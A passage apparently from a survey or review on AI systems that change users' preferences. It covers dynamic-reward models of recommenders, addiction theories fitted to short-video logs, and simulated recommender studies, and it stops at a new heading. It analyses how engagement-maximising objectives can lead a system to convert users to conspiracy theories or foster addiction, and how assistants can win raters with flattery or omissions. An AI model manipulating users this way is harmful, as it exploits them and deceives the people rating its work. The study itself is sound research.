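These models start from the Markov decision process (MDP), the usual mathematical description of a task in reinforcement learning. An MDP has a set of states (the possible situations), a set of actions, a transition rule that gives the probability of each next state, and a reward function that scores each step. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and the best policy earns the highest expected total reward over some number of steps (the horizon).

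The reward function in an MDP never changes. Carroll and colleagues replace it with a family of reward functions, one for each "cognitive state" the person might be in. A cognitive state, written $\theta$, includes anything that affects how the person evaluates the system's actions, such as preferences, beliefs and emotions. The transition rule now covers the person as well as the situation:

$$\mathcal{T}(s_{t+1}, \theta_{t+1} \mid s_t, \theta_t, a_t)$$

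In a Dynamic Reward MDP (DR-MDP), the system takes action $a_t$ in situation $s_t$, when the person is in cognitive state $\theta_t$. The action leads to a new situation and may change the person's cognitive state. In each cognitive state, the person has an opinion of every action, including those the system would take if the person were in a different state. For instance, a sober person can have firm views on whether a friend should hand them the car keys once they are drunk.

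Carroll and colleagues say that a system influences a person if it makes them develop differently from how they would have if the system had done nothing. An objective creates an incentive for influence if every policy that maximises it has this effect. The definition includes side effects, so a system can have such an incentive even if nothing in its training directly rewards changing the person.

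### A user who learns to like conspiracy theories

In the paper's main example, a system decides at each step whether to show conspiracy theories to a man named Bob. If it does, Bob is a conspiracy theorist at the next step. If it leaves him alone, he is in his natural state at the next step. These are his scores:

| Bob's cognitive state | System leaves him alone | System shows conspiracy theories |
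|---|---|---|
| Natural | 10 | −100 |
| Conspiracy theorist | −100 | 100 |

Natural Bob wants the system never to show him this material, even if he becomes a conspiracy theorist, while Converted Bob wants the system always to show it, even if he stops being one.

Suppose the system maximises real-time reward, which scores each step by how Bob feels at that step:

$$U_{\text{RT}} = \sum_{t=0}^{H-1} R_{\theta_t}(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})$$

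Bob begins in his natural state, so the first conspiracy theory scores −100. He is a conspiracy theorist by the second step, and each later one he is shown scores 100. Showing him a conspiracy theory at every one of $H$ steps gives a total of $-100 + 100(H-1)$, while leaving him alone gives $10H$.

| Steps | Always leave him alone | Always show them |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | −100 |
| 2 | 20 | 0 |
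| 3 | 30 | 100 |
| 10 | 100 | 800 |

With three or more steps, the best policy always converts Bob. Over ten steps the system scores 800, but natural Bob would give the same ten steps −1,000. No policy is best by the standards of both Bobs, and Carroll and colleagues call such problems normatively ambiguous.

Someone could object that the scores were chosen to produce this result. If natural Bob dreads becoming a conspiracy theorist, −100 is too mild, and he should object more strongly the longer the conversion would last. Carroll and colleagues reply that converted Bob could then raise his own scores to restore the outcome he prefers, natural Bob could respond, and the adjustments would never end. Adding the scores also assumes that the two Bobs measure satisfaction on the same scale, which nobody knows how to check.

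### Holding people to their first wishes

One apparent remedy, called initial reward, is to score every step by Bob's opinion at the start. The system then leaves natural Bob alone. But if Bob was already a conspiracy theorist when the system learned what he wanted, it will keep showing him conspiracy theories. If he drifts back to his natural state by chance, it will convert him again, against his current wishes. Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in. Relearning his wishes from time to time may not help, because a Bob who has been kept a conspiracy theorist will still ask for conspiracy theories.

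Maximising a person's initial reward can also change the wishes it is supposed to protect. The paper adapts an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he hates it once he becomes one. A system that maximises his initial reward pushes him into poetry and keeps him there, even though he would then score each further step at −10.

Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, model a kind of lock-in that needs no planning. Each simulated person has an assistant that keeps a running estimate of their values and pulls them towards it. Because the estimate trails behind the person, the pull is always towards their past. Meanwhile conditions in society drift, and people learn from experience which values suit them. If we leave out chance and the influence of other people, the paper's update rules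 imply that people's values trail behind conditions by

$$\text{lag} = \frac{v}{w}\left(1 + \frac{\alpha}{\lambda}\right)$$

where $v$ is the speed at which conditions change, $w$ is how fast people learn from experience, $\alpha$ is the strength of the assistant's pull and $\lambda$ is how fast it updates its estimate. With a pull of 0.2 and an update rate of 0.05, people trail five times as far behind as they would without the assistant. Tomašev and colleagues found that a strong fixed pull left the population worse off, and that an assistant whose pull adapts did better.

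This conclusion depends heavily on how the model defines well-being. It assumes there is a best set of values for current conditions and that people do better the closer they come to it, so anything that slows their approach counts as harm. Someone who resists a bad social trend would look maladjusted. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that resistance can be a moral necessity, and they present the model as a quick way to explore possibilities before running larger simulations.

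### What feeds and assistants are trained to maximise

Developers rarely choose between these objectives explicitly, but their training methods imply a choice. A recommender that uses reinforcement learning to maximise total engagement comes closest to maximising real-time reward, because each click reflects what the person wants when they click. In the example of Bob, maximising real-time reward leads the system to convert him.

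Most recommenders in use when Carroll and colleagues wrote were myopic: they chose each item for its own predicted result, without planning ahead. Whether this makes them safer depends on what they predict. In 2016 YouTube ranked videos by how much watching they would lead to over the whole session. If a company repeatedly deploys such a system and retrains it on the data it collects, each round improves the policy in the same way as a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. With accurate enough predictions, the system ends up with the same policy as one that plans over the whole session. Real recommenders filter and rearrange their results, and their users keep changing, so nobody knows how close they come to that policy.

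For assistants, the answer depends on what counts as a step. Raters usually compare complete responses after reading them. If each word is a step, training on these comparisons resembles final reward, which scores everything by the person's opinion at the end, after the response has had its effect. A response that wins the rater over with flattery, an authoritative tone or a convenient omission then scores as well as a better one. If each whole response is a step, the same training is myopic. Training on ratings that users give throughout a conversation would be closer to real-time reward.

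These matches are approximate, and they assume that the system's inputs reveal the person's cognitive state, that different people change in the same ways, and that the training data cover enough cases. When these assumptions fail, the reward model learns a mixture of many people's preferences in different cognitive states. Carroll and colleagues see no reason to expect this mixture to balance people's conflicting wishes well.

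### Planning further ahead

Researchers have disagreed about whether a shorter horizon makes a system safer. Carroll and colleagues show that changing the horizon can make a system more or less safe.

A system trained with a short horizon cannot learn slow forms of influence, such as changing someone's mind over twenty steps when its training episodes last only ten. A short horizon also makes influence less worthwhile when it lowers reward at first, as with Bob, whom a system looking only one or two steps ahead would not influence. The paper proves a general version of this for problems with two cognitive states, no randomness and no way back from the second state to the first. If the average reward per step after the change exceeds the best average available without it, a system that maximises real-time reward will influence the person once its horizon is long enough. The initial loss can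 be any size, because it happens once and the gain continues.

But a system with a short horizon also ignores delayed harm. In the paper's clickbait example, a misleading headline earns a higher reward now but leaves the reader disillusioned with the feed, which lowers later rewards. A system that looks one step ahead always posts the clickbait, while one that looks further ahead can learn to avoid it. YouTube explored longer horizons partly for this reason, and Carroll and colleagues say it succeeded.

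Lengthening a recommender's optimization horizon to remove clickbait might let it learn to make people addicted, a strategy that takes longer to produce reward. Carroll and colleagues present this as a hypothetical and note that nobody has established whether commercial recommenders learn such strategies.

The incentive to influence a person can even appear and then disappear as the horizon grows. In one constructed example, leaving the person alone gives a reward of 1 per step. Changing them gives −10 in each of the first two steps, then 9, 8, 7 and so on, falling by 1 each step. Influence is the best policy only for horizons of 6 to 15 steps. A designer who extended the horizon from 5 steps to 10 would therefore create an incentive that extending it to 20 would avoid.

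### Eight ways to decide whose opinion counts

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives, which they call notions of alignment. The table shows what the best policy under each would do to Bob, the poet and the reader of the feed. Bob and the reader start in their natural states, and the poet starts out ambitious. The clickbait results are for short horizons.

| Notion | Whose opinion scores each step | Bob | The poet | Clickbait |
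|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person at that step | Converts him | Leaves him alone | At the last step only |
| Final reward | The person at the end | Converts him | Pushes him into poetry | No |
| Initial reward | The person at the start | Leaves him alone | Pushes him into poetry | Yes |
| Natural shifts | The person they would have been without the system | Leaves him alone | Pushes him into poetry | Yes |
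| Constrained real-time | The person at that step, with all influence forbidden | Leaves him alone | Leaves him alone | No |
| Myopic | The person now, one step ahead | Leaves him alone | Pushes him into poetry | Yes |
| Privileged | One self that the designer selects | Depends on the self | Depends on the self | Depends on the self |
| ParetoUD | Every self, each with a veto | Leaves him alone | Leaves him alone | No |

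Natural shifts reward is meant to avoid lock-in by judging the system by the preferences the person would have developed without it. However, it does not reward the system for helping the person develop beyond those preferences. The system also still pushes the poet into poetry, because he would have had that ambition without it. Privileged reward works if the designer picks the right self to judge by, but how to pick that self is the original problem.

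ParetoUD, the paper's own proposal, stands for Pareto-unambiguous desirability. A policy $\pi$ passes its main test if every self considers it at least as good as having the system do nothing:

$$EU_\theta(\pi) \;\ge\; EU_\theta(\pi_{\text{noop}}) \quad \text{for every } \theta$$

Here $EU_\theta$ is the expected total reward as that self would score it. Among the policies that pass, the system must choose one it cannot improve for one self without making another worse off. Natural Bob scores each conspiracy theory at −100, compared with 10 for being left alone, so he vetoes all of them, however much converted Bob would enjoy them.

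Only the constrained rule and ParetoUD avoid bad results in all three columns, and they do so by always choosing inaction, which for the feed means showing ordinary news. ParetoUD does allow some action in other cases. In another of the paper's examples, Taylor cannot decide whether to become a cook or a teacher, and the AI could persuade Taylor to do either. Every possible version of Taylor ranks staying undecided last, so ParetoUD allows the AI to encourage one of the two careers. Most influence that people argue about lacks this kind of agreement.

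The drawback of caution is clearest in the case of Diana, who is tired and scrolling on her couch. An AI personal trainer can nudge her to exercise or leave her alone. She doesn't want the nudge while she is tired, but after exercising she is glad of it and wants the trainer to nudge her again the next time she is tired. Carroll and colleagues give Diana the same scores as Bob. Any rule based only on these scores must therefore treat them alike, so a rule that protects Bob from the conspiracy theories also stops the trainer from nudging Diana.

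A fuller model might distinguish Bob's change, which may come through false beliefs, from Diana's, which comes through exercise. Carroll and colleagues accept this, but they doubt that anyone could collect all the relevant information in practice. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion about which of a person's changing moral preferences an AI should follow. Its answer depends on why the preference changed, so developers would need to understand the mechanism. A designer who had that information would still have to judge which mechanisms are legitimate.

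### Adding preferences to the state

An obvious objection is that an ordinary MDP can already handle changing preferences, because its state can include the person's preferences and a single reward function can take them into account.

Changing preferences can be represented in an ordinary Markov decision process (MDP) by including them in the state. Carroll and colleagues prove that once a designer has chosen an objective, there is an ordinary MDP whose best policies are exactly the best policies for that objective, although its state may have to record everything that has happened so far. But the designer still has to write the reward function, and recording in the state that Bob is now a conspiracy theorist does not determine it. When Bob watches another conspiracy theory video, the designer must decide whether to score it 100, as he would now, or −100, as he would have before he was converted.

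The most natural choice is to use the person's current preferences, which is real-time reward. This can lead a system to do something that every version of the person objects to. Suppose someone scores being left alone at 5 and being influenced at 0, and that being influenced raises those scores to 25 and 20. Both before and after, they prefer being left alone by 5 points. But over three steps, leaving them alone gives a total reward of 15, while influencing them twice and then stopping gives 0 + 20 + 25 = 45. A system that maximises real-time reward will therefore influence them at every step except the last.

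A reader who thinks the scores measure happiness might accept this, since the influenced person would then be happier. Carroll and colleagues side with the person's own judgment, on which both selves agree. Their argument is stronger if the scores come from ratings or clicks, because a change that makes someone rate everything higher may not improve their life.

### Influence that people welcome

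Philosophers worked on the problem of changing selves long before recommender systems existed. Parfit considered whether a person could evaluate their life as a whole, from no particular moment in it, and concluded that this was impossible in practice because every evaluation happens at some time. Edna Ullmann-Margalit and L. A. Paul went further and questioned whether anyone can choose rationally between futures that would give them different values, since the choice changes the values they would use to judge it.

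Richard Pettigrew is more hopeful, and proposes that people act on a weighted average of the values of their past, present and future selves. Carroll and colleagues think this is real progress but see two difficulties. People who reconsider the weights at every decision may end up with inconsistent plans. The weights are also hard to separate from the values, because natural Bob's −100 may already reflect how little he cares about the satisfaction of a future conspiracy theorist.

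A similar problem arises in the debate about nudges, which are small changes to how people encounter a choice. L.A. Paul and Cass Sunstein suggested that a nudge is legitimate if people judge themselves better off afterwards. Bob would judge himself better off once converted, so converting him passes this test. Pettigrew's stricter version requires people to agree both before and after the nudge, and ParetoUD extends this idea to long series of actions. Pettigrew's test and ParetoUD would both rule out piano lessons for a child who objects because they hate practising, even if they would be glad of the lessons ten years later.

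That drawback matters because some products are meant to change people. A tutor that didn't change its pupils' interests and beliefs would fail, and so would many therapy chatbots. *Why human-AI relationships need socioaffective alignment* (2025) asks whether AI companions should cater to what their users want now or challenge them for their long-term benefit. Carroll and colleagues doubt that a single correct answer exists, but point out that people help one another in acceptable ways without one. They assume that the designer knows every cognitive state and how each one arises, and the difficulty remains, so better data about users would not remove it.

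Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, accept most of this analysis but reject the preference for inaction, because they consider influence natural and unavoidable. Carroll and colleagues partly concede the point, since a feed always has to show something, and they admit that counting ordinary news as "doing nothing" is somewhat arbitrary. Kanwal and Tran are right that ParetoUD would often recommend inaction, but their claim that inaction always satisfies the rule is slightly too strong. In Taylor's case, inaction passes the veto test but loses to both careers.

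Their alternative is to let a system pursue its best estimate of a person's well-being, within limits on how it may change that person. It should not set their short-term wants against their long-term values or make their factual beliefs less accurate. It may shift their preferences only by a limited amount and at a limited rate, compared with a baseline. The person should endorse the result at the end. When the system is unsure what they want, it should keep their options open.

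The limit on false beliefs could distinguish Bob from Diana if the conspiracy theories are false and the system can tell. The endorsement test could not, because Kanwal and Tran apply it to the person's final preferences, and Bob is content once converted. A cap on the size of the change would also fail, since both of them change by the same amount. Someone must still put numbers on the limits by deciding how to measure a shift in preferences, how much is too much and what baseline to use. For a tutoring system, the baseline might be a human tutor.

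Kanwal and Tran acknowledge that a baseline of no intervention is not enough when a person's existing course is itself harmful, such as in addiction. Someone already addicted to a feed may stay addicted if the system does nothing, and a strict limit on departing from that course could forbid the help they need to stop.

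## Models of habit and addiction, and their fit to viewing records

A company that wants to avoid feeding an addiction has to recognise it first, which requires a model of how past use changes later use. The two-self model of Kleinberg and colleagues leaves out this effect. Economists, psychologists and neuroscientists have built several models that include it, nearly all for drugs, alcohol or cigarettes.

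It is unclear whether these models apply to feeds. Eken, Solak and colleagues note in *Management of Behavioral Addictions via Artificial Intelligence based Digital Technologies* (2026) that the two main diagnostic manuals, DSM-5-TR and ICD-11, both recognise gambling disorder. ICD-11 also includes gaming disorder, which DSM-5-TR lists only as a condition for further study. Eken and colleagues describe excessive social media use as widely studied but without its own diagnosis.

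### Addiction as a consistent plan

Becker and Murphy (1988), in *A Theory of Rational Addiction*, argue that even strong addictions are usually rational, meaning that the addict follows a consistent plan with the future in view. At each moment a person gets utility $u$ from an addictive good $c$, from everything else they consume, $y$, and from a stock $S$ of past consumption:

$$U = \int_0^T e^{-\rho t}\, u\big[y(t), c(t), S(t)\big]\,dt, \qquad \frac{dS}{dt} = c(t) - \delta S(t)$$

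Here $T$ is the length of the person's life, $\rho$ is how heavily they discount the future, and $\delta$ is how fast the effects of past use fade. The full model also lets people spend money to shrink the stock. Only the stock changes, not the utility function, so the model treats a person's changing tastes as part of the state. The person knows how the stock will affect their health and earnings, and chooses the path of consumption with the highest total utility.

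Becker and Murphy call someone potentially addicted if consuming more now leads them to consume more later. For this, past use must make the next unit more attractive, but that isn't enough, because a person who plans ahead also sees the harm mounting. The attraction wins if

$$(\rho + 2\delta)\,\alpha_{cS} > -\alpha_{SS}$$

where $\alpha_{cS}$ is how much each unit of stock adds to the value of consuming one more unit, and $-\alpha_{SS}$ is how quickly the cost of extra stock rises as the stock grows. Suppose these are 1 and 0.5, and $\rho$ is 0.1. If the stock fades at a rate of 0.3, the left side is 0.7 and the person is potentially addicted. If it fades at 0.1, the left side is only 0.3 and they are not, although past use makes the next unit just as attractive as before. A stock that lingers does harm for longer, so the planner holds back.

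If the attraction is strong enough, the steady level of use becomes a tipping point. People slightly above it drift up to heavy use and people slightly below it drift down to none, so a period of stress can leave someone permanently addicted. The model also implies that strong addictions end abruptly.

The evidence that addicts look ahead comes mostly from smoking. The US Surgeon General first reported on smoking in 1964, and by 1975 cigarette consumption per person was an estimated 34% lower as a result. Expected price rises are a sharper test, because a forward-looking addict cuts down before the rise and a myopic one doesn't.

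If the theory applied to a feed, revealed preference would hold even for heavy viewers, who would be watching because it is the best thing they can do given their stock of past viewing. Becker and Murphy accept that addicts are often miserable, but argue that they would be "even more unhappy" if someone stopped them. A user model built on this theory has to store the person's stock, how fast it fades, and how far ahead the person looks.

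### Cues that trigger mistakes

Many addicts behave in ways that a consistent plan does not easily explain. In 2000, 70% of American smokers said they wanted to quit completely and 41% stopped for at least a day while trying to, but only 4.7% lasted more than three months. Bernheim and Rangel (2005), in *From neuroscience to public policy*, point out that withdrawal is worst at the beginning, so people often relapse after getting through most of the discomfort. Some addicts check themselves into locked clinics or take a drug that makes alcohol sickening, but a consistent planner would have no reason to limit their own options this way.

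Bernheim and Rangel accept that drug users respond to expected price rises. They think people sometimes use a substance rationally and sometimes by mistake, when a fast, crude system for forecasting rewards overrides slower thinking. The formal model in *Addiction and Cue-Triggered Decision Processes* (Bernheim and Rangel, 2004) assumes that experience sensitises people to cues that trigger mistaken use, and that addicts know this and try to manage it.

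A person in addictive state $s$ chooses a way of life $a$, which may expose them to cues, avoid cues or take them into rehabilitation. They also decide whether they intend to use. Leaving aside limits at the top and bottom of the scale, the value of being in state $s$ is

$$V_s = \max\; \Big\{ u_s^a + q\,b_s^a + \gamma\big[(1-q)\,V_{s-1} + q\,V_{s+1}\big] \Big\}$$

Here $u$ is the benefit of the way of life, $b$ is the benefit of using, $\gamma$ is the weight on the future and $q$ is the probability of use. If the person intends to use, $q$ is 1. If they intend to abstain, $q$ is the probability that a cue makes them use anyway, which is zero in rehabilitation. Each use raises the state by one and each abstention lowers it by one, but nobody who has ever used returns to state 0.

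Suppose Ann intends to watch videos every evening this week, and does. Ben intends not to watch, but each evening he has a 90% chance of giving in to a notification. The probability that he watches on all seven evenings is $0.9^7$, or about 48%, and when he does, the app records the same seven evenings for both of them. Yet a result in Bernheim and Rangel's appendix implies that removing cues such as these notifications would make no difference to Ann, provided she always prefers to watch, and would leave Ben strictly better off.

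A user model of this kind has to store how sensitive the person has become, which cues they met and what they intended. A platform records the notifications it sends, but not cues such as a bus stop or a bad day at work, and it has no record of intentions. *A Foundation for Cue-Triggered Behavior* presents a later two-self model, and testing all its implications likewise requires data other than choices.

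Becker and Murphy cite American soldiers who became addicted to heroin or opium in Vietnam as an example of how temporary stress can create a lasting addiction, but add that most of them gave up drugs after returning home. Bernheim and Rangel emphasise that the same soldiers relapsed far less than other young male addicts, plausibly because there were fewer reminders of drug use at home. Their explanation accounts better for the difference between the two groups, which the stock of past use alone doesn't predict.

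### Wanting that outlasts liking

Robinson and Berridge (2024) argue in *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On* that, in vulnerable people, repeated drug use makes the brain's dopamine system over-react to cues. In their theory, this system produces wanting, not pleasure, so the drug's pull keeps growing even if the person likes it no more than before, or less. The sensitivity can last for years after the last dose.

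Much of the evidence that wanting and liking can diverge comes from animals. Rats that had lost 98–99% of the dopamine in the relevant brain regions never ate or drank voluntarily, yet their faces showed normal enjoyment when researchers put something sweet in their mouths. In a study of people who used cocaine, participants could press one button for a very low dose of the drug or another for salt water. They said that both buttons were worthless and that they had pressed them equally, but they had pressed the cocaine button more. A randomised trial of AI chatbots also found that wanting and liking diverged.

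The rational addiction model could still describe the choices of someone who wants a drug more than they like it, because their accumulated past use does raise their consumption. But the extra "value" it assigns to the next unit would measure only how strongly they want it. A user model would therefore need to record wanting and liking separately. It would also need to record the setting, because craving depends on it. Flight attendants who smoke, for example, typically feel little craving until a long flight is nearly over. Susceptibility also varies between people, and only 25–40% of those who try heroin become addicted. Robinson and Berridge are more tentative about behavioural addictions, where they describe a "potential role" for their theory.

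### Habit, planning and a signal that never settles

Models from reinforcement learning give the simulated person two ways of valuing an action. A habitual, or model-free, system remembers how well each action has paid off. A planning, or model-based, system works out consequences from a map of the world. A parameter $\beta$, unrelated to the one in the Boltzmann rule, sets the weight on planning:

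$$Q(s,a) = \beta\, Q_{\text{plan}}(s,a) + (1-\beta)\, Q_{\text{habit}}(s,a)$$

Suppose opening an app has a habit value of 8 and a planning value of 2, while going to bed has a habit value of 3 and a planning value of 7. If $\beta$, the weight on planning, is 0.3, the combined values are 6.2 for the app and 4.2 for bed, so the person opens the app. If $\beta$ is 0.6, the values are 4.4 and 5.4, so the person goes to bed.

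The habitual system learns only by repetition. If the app stops being fun and its reward drops to 2, a system that closes a tenth of the gap between its stored value and the new reward on each visit needs 18 more visits before the app's value falls below that of going to bed. To represent this persistence, a user model has to store two values for each action and the weight used to combine them.

In ordinary learning, the brain adjusts its estimate of a reward by smaller amounts as the estimate approaches the true value. A. David Redish proposed in 2004 that addictive drugs break this process by causing a dopamine surge that the brain treats as "better than expected" every time. If the surge is worth at least 2 and the brain learns at a rate of 0.1, each use adds at least 0.2 to the drug's learned value, so the value never stops rising with continued use. A video has no such pharmacological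 effect, so the model would need another source for the surge to apply to a feed.

Robinson and Berridge accept that urges to perform drug-taking actions may play a part in addiction, but argue that habit alone cannot explain it. An automatic habit takes over when attention lapses, as when someone lights a cigarette after finishing an apple, whereas a drug user may need considerable ingenuity to find money and a dealer. Their argument is weaker for feeds, because opening an app takes no ingenuity, but it is stronger when someone works around their own time limit or borrows a phone after deleting the app.

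| Account | What use changes | What a viewing log leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Rational addiction | The value of the next unit | How fast the stock fades, how far ahead the person looks |
| Cue-triggered mistakes | Sensitivity to cues | Most cues, what the person intended |
| Incentive sensitisation | Wanting | Liking, the setting |
| Habit and planning | The learned value of an action | Which system made the choice |
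| Redish's model | A learned value that keeps rising | The size of the surge |

### An addiction equation fitted to short videos

Only the stock of past use looks easy to calculate from a viewing log. Xu, Yi and colleagues (2026) calculated it from two public datasets in *Unveiling and Simulating Short-Video Addiction Behaviors via Economic Addiction Theory*. THU has about 1.02 million interactions from 10,000 volunteers on a short-video app, or roughly 100 each. KuaiRec covers 1,411 users of the Chinese platform Kuaishou, nearly all of whom saw nearly all of 3,327 videos. The researchers counted a new session whenever more than 60 minutes passed between a user's videos.

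For each video they estimated

$$p = aC - \tfrac{1}{2}bC^2 + wCT$$

where $C$ is the base-10 logarithm of one plus the number of seconds watched, and $T$ is a stock built from earlier videos in the session. The outcome $p$, which they treat as utility, is the predicted probability of a click plus the share of the video that the person watched. If the predicted probability is 0.5 and someone watches 24 seconds of a 30-second video, $p$ is 0.5 + 0.8 = 1.3.

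Xu and colleagues interpret $w$ as the intensity of addiction and $a/b$ as its duration. They found a positive $w$ in both datasets, and durations of 6.7 minutes in THU and 4.9 in KuaiRec. The intensity was near zero for people who had watched fewer than 100 videos, highest for those who had watched 100–200, and moderate for those who had watched more than 300, whose durations were longer.

They also fitted the equation to other services and found almost no effect on a shopping site. In a feed of mixed posts, the addictive phase lasted about 30 seconds for text and two to three minutes for video, and it was longest in the short-video app.

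### What else could make $w$ positive

Watch time appears on both sides of the equation. Watching more of a video raises both $C$ and $p$, because $p$ includes the share watched, so part of the relationship between them is built in. This doesn't by itself make $w$ positive, since $w$ depends on whether $p$ differs between people who watched for the same time but had different stocks. It might differ for several ordinary reasons.

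One is that some people like the app more than others. Ann and Ben, two imaginary users, watch the same number of videos. Each video lasts 10 or 110 seconds, and they always watch 90% of it. Ann gets a long video 80% of the time and Ben 20%, at random. The click model gives Ann a probability of 0.8 for every video and Ben 0.4. Nothing either of them has watched affects what follows.

If the stock is the value of $C$ for the previous video, fitting the equation to their combined records gives $a$ = 1.85, $b$ = 1.22 and $w$ = 0.11. All three are positive, as in an addiction. The estimate of $w$ is positive because the viewer is more likely to be Ann when the stock is high, and Ann has a higher $p$ whatever she watched before. Fitting the equation to each viewer's records separately gives a $w$ of exactly zero.

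Xu and colleagues also fitted individual users, which removes differences between people but not between sessions. Someone may enjoy every video more on a sofa than in a queue. Feeds also adapt. If a long view leads the ranker to pick a better next video, $p$ rises because the content improved. That explanation is weaker for KuaiRec, where most people saw the same videos, though possibly in a different order. The form of the equation could also contribute. People who watch one video for a long time often do the same with the next, so $CT$ tends to rise with $C^2$ and can pick up any curvature that the squared term misses.

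The individual results are also difficult to interpret. Xu and colleagues report the proportion of "addictive users", those with a positive $w$, as 49.3% for men and 50.7% for women, and as 35.9%, 34.1% and 30.0% for three age groups from youngest to oldest. Each set adds up to 100%, so the figures are probably shares of the addictive users, not rates within each group. They cannot all be rates, because if about half of both men and women had a positive $w$, so would about half of the whole sample, and at least one age group would have to reach that level. Without knowing how many people of each age were in the sample, readers cannot conclude that the young are more prone to addiction.

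Xu and colleagues describe the stock as cumulative watch time, but in their main analysis each video has a tenth of the weight of the one before. If someone watches ten videos for equal times, the first makes up 90% of the stock. Becker and Murphy's rule would put the most weight on the latest video instead, but at the same rate of fading, that video would still make up 90% of the stock. Xu and colleagues report that $a/b$ changed little at other rates of fading.

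The fitted equation also leaves out much of Becker and Murphy's theory, including separate terms for the stock and its square, which represent the harm from past use. Without them, a positive $w$ means that a larger stock always raises $p$, so accumulated viewing never produces fatigue. The equation also can't be used to check the condition for potential addiction, because it omits $\alpha_{SS}$ and the person's discounting. A positive $w$ corresponds to a positive $\alpha_{cS}$, which Becker and Murphy say "is by no means sufficient".

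The rise and fall that Xu and colleagues call addiction and recovery therefore comes from the squared term. When the stock is empty, $p$ peaks where $C$ equals $a/b$, and $C$ measures the time spent on a single video. So 6.7 minutes is closer to the viewing time that gives one video its highest $p$ than to the point in a session when addiction gives way to fatigue. This could also explain why the services differ, since text takes less time to consume than video. Xu and colleagues cite in support an earlier study in which students watched for an average of 5.63 minutes, but judging by its title, that study was about video lectures.

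Because the stock restarts with every session, the equation cannot represent withdrawal, a failed attempt to stop, or a habit that forms over weeks. The KuaiRec records span two months, so researchers could try a stock that carries over from day to day. They could also shuffle the videos within each person's sessions and refit the equation. If $w$ stayed the same, the order of viewing would not explain it.

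Economists who study smoking usually compare rival explanations. *Rational Addictive Behavior and Cigarette Smoking* (2000), a working paper that dates from 1990, derives separate predictions for rational addicts, myopic addicts and non-addicts, then tests them on survey data. Xu and colleagues fit only the addiction equation. A comparable test for an app would need something like an expected price rise, such as a usage limit that the company announces a week ahead. Field experiments on self-control in phone use have come closer to such a test than viewing logs can.

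### AddictSim

Xu and colleagues then used the equation as a reward to train AddictSim, a language model that imitates viewers. It receives a person's last five videos and current stock, and predicts how long they will watch the next video. Training begins with the average values of $a$, $b$ and $w$, and then switches to each user's own.

AddictSim predicts viewing better than the alternatives. On THU, its average error per session was 2.03, compared with 2.28 for the next-best training method and 6.84 for the untrained model. For single videos the margin was small, 0.63 against 0.65. However, the closest alternatives used the same addiction equation as their reward, so the comparison shows the benefit of training in two stages. Testing the addiction term would have required a version with $w$ set to zero.

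The simulated viewers also reproduce the rise and fall in utility. But Xu and colleagues calculated that utility with the equation they had used for training, so the match is a check that the training worked and adds no independent evidence that real viewers follow the pattern.

Finally, they tested two algorithms that reorder a session to promote less popular categories of video. The peak fell from 6.7 minutes to about 2.3 and $w$ became negative, which they interpret as a substantial reduction in addiction. The simulation only reorders videos a person had already watched, so every session contains as many videos as before and nobody can leave early. Shorter viewing might mean that people are less addicted, or that they like the new order less.

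Xu and colleagues point out that a platform could also use the simulator to schedule content so that adults keep coming back "without reaching the threshold of burnout".

### Recommenders paired with simulated addicts

Fitting a model to logs leaves the cause of heavy use uncertain. In a simulation, researchers choose the cause and can study how a recommender affects users with it. In *Balancing Benefits and Risks*, Bolis, Livella and colleagues (2025) gave simulated users the habitual and planning systems and paired them with a recommender that learns which of four kinds of content each user accepts. Users move between healthy, neutral and social media states, and heavy use leads to a state of unpleasant after-effects. The researchers attribute overuse to people's limited knowledge and planning ability, so their model doesn't need an equivalent of Redish's surge.

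They ran 900 simulations for each setting. The recommender learned which content each user found most rewarding, and users who relied more on planning were less likely to become addicted. When the researchers hid the healthy state from users, many more became addicted. They conclude that people with accurate knowledge of their surroundings stay healthy, while those who overlook the subtle harms of heavy use become dependent.

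The evidence for that conclusion is weaker than it looks. Bolis and colleagues count a user as addicted whenever the user is not following the best possible policy, which includes anyone who is still learning. They also made the healthy state invisible by setting the probability of reaching it to zero. Addiction rose even among users with no planning system, who have no model of the world to get wrong, so the change may have removed the healthy option itself. That would have made more "addiction" inevitable.

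A year later, Livella, Bolis and colleagues used a narrower definition in *Mitigating Problematic Social Media Use through Paired Recommender Systems with Contrasting Objectives* (2026). They divided each run into 200-step segments and classed users as addicted if they chose short-term rewards too often, and as balanced if they alternated between social media and healthy activities. In their model, for example, a brief visit had a 50% chance of turning into a long one, which could have harmful after-effects.

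Livella and colleagues' recommender has two modules. One gains a point when the user accepts a recommendation and loses a point when the user rejects it. The other gains a point when the user avoids content and loses a point for prolonged use. They compared this recommender with one whose two modules both optimize for engagement, running 200 simulations of 100,000 steps for each type of user.

With the recommender that pursued only engagement, most users for whom the content was largely addictive ended up addicted, while those for whom it was largely harmless gradually left. Balanced use was rare. Adding the restraining module produced more balanced use, but over time many users left altogether. This approach worked better when the engagement module learned slowly. Letting both modules learn from every interaction worked best, greatly reducing addiction in all the groups, and it still worked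 with 16 kinds of content. Livella and colleagues describe these results in words, without giving effect sizes, and acknowledge that some addiction persisted in difficult conditions.

They treat users who leave as a problem for the platform's sustainability, though leaving might be the best outcome for a person who finds most of the content addictive.

The restraining module depends on information that a real feed lacks. Livella and colleagues decide in advance which content is addictive for whom and which states are harmful, and they tell the module when a visit has become too long. A platform can measure the length of a visit, but the module would lose a point for an hour of piano lessons as well as for an hour of videos that someone meant to turn off.

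## What systems learn when trained on simulated users

Simulations can also show how a system would influence people if it could and its objective did not restrain it. Researchers could not ethically run that experiment on real people, least of all on people with addictions. For some of its tests, *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) replaced the participants with language models, which let the researchers prompt the system under test to behave more adversarially than was acceptable with people.

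Developers also simulate users for ordinary training. *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (2026) describes improving an assistant before real users use it by training it to maximise a simulated user's average rating across a conversation.

### A recommender that polarises its users

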